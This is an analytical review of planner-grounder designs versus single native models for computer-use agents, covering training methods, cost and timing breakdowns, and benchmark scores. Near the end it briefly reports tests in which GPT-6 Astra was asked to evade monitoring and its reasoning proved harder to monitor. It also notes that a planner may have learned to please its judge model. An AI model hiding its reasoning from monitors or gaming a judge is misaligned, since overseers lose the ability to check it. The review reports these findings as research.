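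The scoring may also have favoured the planner. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored the training attempts partly on whether the plans were coherent, which the actor can't change. The same model judged success on the test tasks, so the planner may have learned in part to write plans that this model scores highly. In a check on 100 attempts, the model's score matched the majority score of three people about 88% of the time.

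Wu and colleagues think joint training did worse because one set of parameters had to learn two roles with competing aims. They didn't train two separate models together, which they say would roughly double the cost. In *SWIRL*, Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025) had already trained two separate models for phone tasks, updating one for a while with the other frozen and then swapping. The planner, called the Navigator, writes an instruction for each step, and the Interactor turns it into an action. Alternating saves memory because only the model in training has to be loaded for updates. Lu and colleagues also prove that, under idealised updates, no round of training lowers the expected reward.

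In the scores Deng and colleagues compiled, SWIRL got 51.65% of steps right on GUI-Odyssey, while their own system, which kept its executor frozen, got 53.69%. The two systems differ in too many ways to conclude that training SWIRL's executor didn't help, but there is no sign here of a large benefit.

### What it means for the planner to benefit more

Wu and colleagues gave the planner and the actor the same 320 tasks and training settings, and the planner improved more. This supports, with some uncertainty, the claim that training a planner is more worthwhile than training an actor, but it doesn't show that a planner is harder to train. If difficulty means the amount of training needed for each extra percentage point, the planner was easier to train.

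The actor's lack of progress has several possible explanations. It may have had little to learn, since its job was to choose a numbered element for a clearly stated step. A score at the end of the task also gives very little information about any one click, whereas grounders have improved with rewards for each click. Or the actor may be hard to improve, perhaps partly because it is smaller than the planner. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure how often the actor carried out the planner's steps correctly before and after training.

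Wu and colleagues also varied the size of each part without training it. They fitted the line $y=\alpha\log x+\beta$, where $x$ is model size in billions of parameters and $y$ is the success rate. The slope $\alpha$ was 16.0 for the planner, 12.0 for the actor, 5.6 for the memory module and 15.6 for all of them together. They don't give the base of the logarithm. Doubling the planner's size would add about 11 percentage points if the logarithm is natural and about 5 if it is base 10. Doubling the actor's size would add three quarters as much.

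They conclude that planning is the main bottleneck, but the actor's slope is three quarters of the planner's, so the actor matters too. The slopes are also uncertain. They tested three sizes of Qwen model and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so each line was probably fitted to four data points. If so, the reported quality of fit implies standard errors of about 5 for both slopes, which is larger than the difference between them. The planner's slope is slightly steeper than the slope for all modules, but its line starts more than five points lower, so enlarging all the modules still gave the best results.

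These slopes concern model capacity, which is separate from ease of training. A part could need a large model and still learn quickly from a few examples.

Deng and colleagues' error analysis shows how training one part can move the bottleneck. After they trained a 7-billion-parameter Coordinator and a 4-billion-parameter State Tracker, errors from losing track of progress fell from 14% to 2%, and planning errors fell from 12% to 4%. Perception errors and failures on unfamiliar screens, which they attribute to the frozen executor, stayed about the same, and they now regard the executor's perception as the main limit.

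### When a planner needs examples first

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. Paglieri and colleagues tested what this means for planning in the survival game Crafter. They trained a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which could write a new plan before acting or keep its old one. Here, planning means deciding when to plan and writing the plan, while acting means choosing each move. They used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that typically estimates the expected reward with a second model instead of comparing a group of attempts.

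When reinforcement learning was applied directly, the version that could plan did worse than the version that only acted. A second attempt began with supervised fine-tuning on 1,024 games played by a larger model, which had planned at varying intervals and in 16 styles. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning worked better with planning than without it. Even before reinforcement learning, a model trained on both moves and plans got further in the game than one trained on the same moves alone.

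The trained model scored slightly higher than the untrained 70-billion-parameter model of the same family (0.387 compared with 0.379) and wrote 85% fewer tokens. It also followed human-written plans well enough to collect diamonds, which it never managed alone. These results come from one small model in one game, and a model that already plans well may not need the examples.

Vattikonda and colleagues also found that, for web agents, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone on both of their benchmarks. On the simpler one, MiniWoB++, the combination matched the best result of supervised fine-tuning with 55% of the computation. Switching to reinforcement learning worked best early in the supervised stage, but not at the very beginning. Their agent is one model that makes all the decisions, so these results don't isolate planning.

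Examples can also do harm. In AgentFlow, the untrained planner, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave an average accuracy of 38.5% on six sets of questions and puzzles. These were the changes when Li and colleagues replaced or trained it, with the other modules frozen:

| Planner | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | +5.8 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's trajectories | −19.0 points |
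| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | +17.2 points |

Fine-tuning the planner to copy a better one halved the system's accuracy. Li and colleagues explain that supervised fine-tuning rewards the planner for matching the teacher's words, not for solving the task, so it doesn't learn to respond to tool results or recover from mistakes. DAgger tries to solve this problem with imitation. But the problem doesn't fully explain why the planner got so much worse than it was before training, and a poor choice of data or training settings may have contributed.

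After reinforcement learning, the planner changed its tools to suit the questions. On medical questions, Google's share of tool calls fell from 66.2% to 10.9% and Wikipedia's rose from zero to 59.8%, even though nobody had labelled Wikipedia as the right choice.

In CODA, by contrast, supervised fine-tuning raised the planner's score by nearly seven points. Its training examples came from planners that had the same base model and worked with the same executor, and a judge had filtered out most of the failures. AgentFlow's examples came from a different, stronger model, whose choices may not have suited a 7-billion-parameter planner. Plan-and-Act's planner also learned well from GPT-4o's plans, but those were based on sequences of actions that had already worked. So the source of a planner's examples may matter as much as the training method.

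Some newer systems use each training method for a different purpose. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a single model that first learns from verified trajectories to write valid commands, find elements and choose actions. The model then practises whole tasks with a reward for completing them, which is meant to improve long-range planning, progress tracking and error recovery.

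## One model for both levels, or two

Researchers call a model like UI-Mate a native agent because it uses the same parameters to plan and to find elements on the screen. Other native agents include ByteDance's UI-TARS models, the open OpenCUA models from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI, and the Claude, GPT and Gemini models when they operate a computer by themselves.

Simular's Agent S2 is a modular agent. It starts a task by looking up similar past tasks and sometimes searching the web. A general-purpose model uses the results to write an overall plan. At each step, the model looks at a new screenshot and writes an instruction, a small grounder turns the instruction into coordinates, and a program clicks there. The general-purpose model then checks whether the click worked, which Simular calls reflection. The planner makes the middle decision, as it does in the other modular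 agents below unless stated otherwise.

### How one model learns both levels

A training example for a native agent typically pairs the request, the earlier actions and a screenshot with a short written thought and an action, including its coordinates. If $x$ is the input, $m$ the thought and $a$ the action, the loss in supervised fine-tuning splits into two parts:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(m,a\mid x)=-\log \pi_\theta(m\mid x)-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid m,x)$$

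When one model handles both levels, training on the thought teaches it to decide what to do, and training on the coordinates teaches it to turn that decision into a click in the right place. Both adjust the same parameters. A pair of coordinates takes only about a dozen tokens, so a long thought can easily dominate the loss. This may be one reason some developers teach grounding separately beforehand.

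*Co-EPG* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to train a native agent. Some developers train directly on large sets of trajectories, others start with grounding examples and move on to planning, and some add reinforcement learning on live tasks. Recorded clicks don't include the reasoning behind them, so the training data for AGUVIS, an earlier native agent, adds a generated "inner monologue". UI-TARS and OpenCUA were also trained on actions with written reasoning added.

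This training can greatly improve a model's performance. OSWorld-Verified is a set of 369 desktop tasks, and Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the scores that the benchmark's maintainers have checked. Qwen2.5-VL-32B completed 3.9% of the tasks, while OpenCUA-32B, which started from that model, completed 34.8%. At 72 billion parameters, the scores were 5.0% and 45.0%. These scores don't show how much of the gain came from better planning and how much from better clicking.

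### What the grounder never sees

A native agent can still use the goal and everything that happened earlier when it produces coordinates. A separate grounder usually can't, so it has to guess at anything the planner's description leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which the agent has to find a parking space within 10 miles of a zip code. Their planner correctly decided to type "10" and described the target as the miles input field where the maximum distance goes. The grounder missed the box. After another round of training, the planner used the box's own label, "MILES FROM LOCATION", and the grounder found it. (The grounder had also had more training by then, so the better description may not deserve all the credit.)

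A grounder without a memory can also make the same mistake repeatedly. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) ran the GTA1 grounder with OpenAI's o3 as planner and asked the agent to make Bing the default search engine in Chrome. The planner gave the correct instruction, to open the list of search engines and scroll to Bing, but the grounder kept pointing at the tab bar. The planner detected that the list hadn't changed but repeated the instruction. One such loop took about 18 steps and 27 minutes, and cost $8.47.

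This pattern, a correct plan with repeated wrong coordinates, appeared in 23% of GTA1's failures. The test had only 39 tasks, so that is probably only a few runs. Native agents also repeat actions that do nothing, but their own history at least shows them where they have already clicked.

### Training the two models in turns

A planner can learn to write descriptions that its grounder understands. Zhao and colleagues built Co-EPG to do this while also improving the grounder. The planner describes the target element and chooses the type of action and any text to enter. Each round has four stages:

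1. Both models learn from the current set of plans by supervised fine-tuning.
2. The planner practises with GRPO. Its own grounder and two larger Qwen models each try to find the element from the planner's description.
3. The improved planner, together with other models, writes new plans for the recorded steps.
4. Several grounders, including the newly trained one, test these plans, and the plans that lead to the right element form the next training set.

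In the second stage, the planner earns nothing if the action type or text is wrong. Otherwise its reward is

$$r=\sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[\text{grounder } j \text{ hits the target}],\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{\sigma_j c_j}}{\sum_n e^{\sigma_n c_n}}$$

where $c_j$ is the average log-probability that grounder $j$ gives to its coordinates and $\sigma_j$ is a fixed number, set higher for the planner's own grounder so that it counts for more. As printed, the formula does the opposite. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a higher $\sigma_j$ lowers the weight. The published formula may simply leave out a step.

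These are the shares of recorded steps that the agents got right on Multimodal-Mind2Web, a version of Mind2Web with screenshots:

| Planner and grounder | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters each | 53.5% | 55.0% | 58.4% |
| The same, without GRPO | 52.6% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| 3 billion parameters each | 46.6% | 48.8% | 51.4% |
| The same, without GRPO | 44.9% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

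The share of plans that led a grounder to the right element also rose, from 79.4% to 88.3%, and the number of plans per task rose from 2.25 to 6.11.

Most of the improvement came from the growing set of tested plans. The larger pair gained 4.9 points between the first and third rounds with GRPO and 3.9 without it. When the planner's own grounder was the only source of reward, the pair scored 56.5%, the same as without GRPO. The extra two points appeared only when the larger Qwen models helped score the plans. So the results give little support to the idea that the planner learned from its own grounder in particular. Zhao and colleagues also didn't freeze one model while training the other for all three rounds, which would have shown whether each model's improvement depended on the other's.

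A single model trained to do everything got 50.1% of steps right. The pair's reported advantage over it is 3.4 points, but the pair's score includes GRPO. Without GRPO, the advantage is 2.5 points, and the pair has twice as many parameters as the single model.

Co-EPG's margins over native agents from other groups are also small. It beat AGUVIS-7B by 1.2 points on the web steps, and UI-TARS-7B by 1.4 points (83.1% to 81.7%) on AndroidControl, a set of recorded phone tasks. It seems to use data efficiently, with 6,862 labelled web steps compared with AGUVIS's 283,500, though it also used other models to write and test its plans.

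### Where the time and money go

Splitting the work lets developers use a small, cheap model for the clicks. To measure the effect, Abhyankar and colleagues timed Agent S2 and GTA1 on their 39 tasks. Agent S2 used GPT-4.1 for planning and a 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS model for grounding. GTA1 used o3 to propose at least four candidate actions at every step and then to pick one, which the table calls judging.

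| Share of time | Agent S2 | GTA1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 53.5% | 74.6% |
| Reflection or judging | 33.6% | 22.5% |
| Grounding | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Looking up past tasks and web pages | 3.1% | – |
| Screenshots and actions | 3.3% | 1.1% |

Grounding is quick because the model reads one screenshot and writes 12 tokens. The planner rereads the whole history at every step, and late steps can take three times as long as early ones. On one task, Agent S2 took more than 40 minutes to create a restricted user account, and GTA1 took almost twice as long.

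These shares understate the time lost to bad grounding, because the agent has to plan again after each miss. When Abhyankar and colleagues counted the steps lost to misses as grounding time, grounding's share of GTA1's time rose from 2% to 12%.

They put the average cost of a GTA1 task at $2.43, but the token counts and prices they list add up to about $307 for the 39 tasks, or $7.87 each. By either calculation, grounding accounts for less than 1% of the cost, so merging the grounder into the planner would save almost nothing directly. A native agent could save much more by dropping the reflection, the judging and the extra candidate plans, but a modular agent could drop those too.

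Calling the planner less often should help more. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out a short sequence of actions for every OSWorld task and marked which actions a person could perform without looking at the screen again. Spreadsheet tasks needed 13.2 actions on average but only 4.5 looks at the screen. A planner could output several actions at once, and a small model could carry them out. But if something unexpected appeared partway through, the small model would have to detect it and choose a response, which requires more than grounding.

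They also report that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures are Agent S2's success rate, 41.4%, divided by two versions of an efficiency score that also penalises long failures, so they don't directly measure extra steps on successful tasks.

### Whole-task scores

In 2025, a separate grounder could more than double an agent's success rate. On OSWorld-Verified, o3 completed 23.0% of tasks alone and 51.0% with Jedi-7B as its grounder. With Agent S2.5, the successor to Agent S2, o3 completed 56.0%.

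The next version, Agent S3, completed 62.6% of tasks with GPT-5 and 66.0% with Claude Opus 4.5. Making ten attempts and choosing the best raised the Opus 4.5 result to 72.6%. Three months later, in March 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.1% in one attempt without a framework.

Most of the leading entries are now native. The table shows verified OSWorld-Verified scores from August 2026 or earlier, except GPT-5.5's, which R&D World (2026) took from OpenAI's launch materials. OSWorld 2.0 is a newer test with 108 much longer tasks. Its scores in the table include partial credit and come from OpenAI, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* and the benchmark tracker Steel. "Framework" means a larger system built around one or more models, with or without a separate grounder.

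| System | Design | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Framework | 90.2% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Native | 86.0% | 66.1% |
| Pointer Agent with Claude Opus 4.7 | Framework | 83.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Native | 83.4% | 70.6% |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | Native | 80.4% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Native | 78.7% | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Native | 73.1% | – |
| Simular's Sai | Framework | – | 73.0% |
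| GPT-6 Astra | Native | – | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Native | – | 59.0% |

Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0, but Steel notes that Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading. Credit for partly finished work also makes these agents look more reliable than they are. Sai, from the makers of Agent S2, fully completed only 28.25% of the tasks, at $15.70 per task.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

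Frameworks still lead on OSWorld-Verified, but this may have little to do with separating planning from grounding. Pointer's framework raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 72.1% to 81.5%, removing about a third of its failures. It also let Sonnet run code, which the model couldn't do without the framework, and a single command can replace dozens of clicks in a spreadsheet. The Intelligence-Indeed agent could run code too.

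Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, is now of limited use for comparing designs because agents can score close to 100%. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* (2026) lists an agent called Hark at 97.7% in human evaluation, but does not specify whether it is native or modular.

Google's products have also moved towards one general model. *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash* (Quiros, 2026) announced computer use as a built-in tool of that model. *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that developers previously needed a dedicated Gemini 2.5 model.

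### When a second model still helps

Small models have the most to gain from being paired with another model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 27.4% of the OSWorld-Verified tasks by itself, and o3 completed 23.0%. GTA1-7B, which is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with further grounding training, completed 53.1% with o3 as its planner. The GTA1 system also generates several candidate actions and can run code, but Jedi-7B, which couldn't run code, did nearly as well with o3. In both pairs, o3 seems to have supplied the planning that the small model lacked, and the small model the grounding that o3 lacked.

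This argument has since weakened. Holo3-35B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, reached 80.4% as a single model in April 2026. Someone who can afford a frontier model as the planner can now usually use it for the clicking too. People who have to run everything on their own hardware, perhaps for privacy, must still choose between one small model and two. The best evidence on that choice is Co-EPG's 2.5-point advantage with twice the parameters.

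Small native agents may also depend heavily on the programs they trained for. EvoCUA-8B completed 46.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 10.9% of those in OpenComputer, according to Wizwand's *Computer Use on OpenComputer*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell much less, from 72.1% to 64.4%. However, the general-purpose Qwen3.5-9B completed only 7.8% of the OpenComputer tasks, so the cause may be that small models have trouble with harder tasks, rather than specialisation.

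A modular agent lets a team adapt to unfamiliar software by retraining only the part that needs it. If an engineering program has strange icons, the team can train only the grounder. If the icons are ordinary but the workflow is unusual, they can train the planner, as Sun and colleagues did for scientific programs. Fine-tuning a native agent on one program risks making it worse at something else, and customers usually can't retrain a closed model. They can still give it instructions or stored routines, which don't require a separate grounder.

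OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) describes training the company's own models on specialised work by turning a contract-software firm's workflows into training tasks. OpenAI wants the models to learn a company's business rules, carry out long workflows and check the results. It doesn't list finding buttons as a goal, which suggests that what the strongest models lack with new software is mostly knowledge of how people use it, which a separate grounder wouldn't provide.

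The split is probably most useful for diagnosing errors. Abhyankar and colleagues could tell that the grounder was at fault in the Bing task by comparing the planner's instruction with where the click landed. They could also have given the grounder a better instruction and watched what changed, since its only other input was the screenshot.

A native agent often writes down its intention too, but it may choose a button for reasons that never appear in the text, so correcting the text may not correct the click. Stronger models may also write less. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and attributes this partly to the model's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Those tests explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes.

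Developers can get much of the benefit of a split without training a second model by calling the same model twice. In the first call, the model describes the next action. In the second, it gets only that description and the screenshot, and finds the element. If it finds the right element from a person's description but not from its own, the problem is in its description. The extra call takes time, so it makes more sense for testing an agent than for everyday use.
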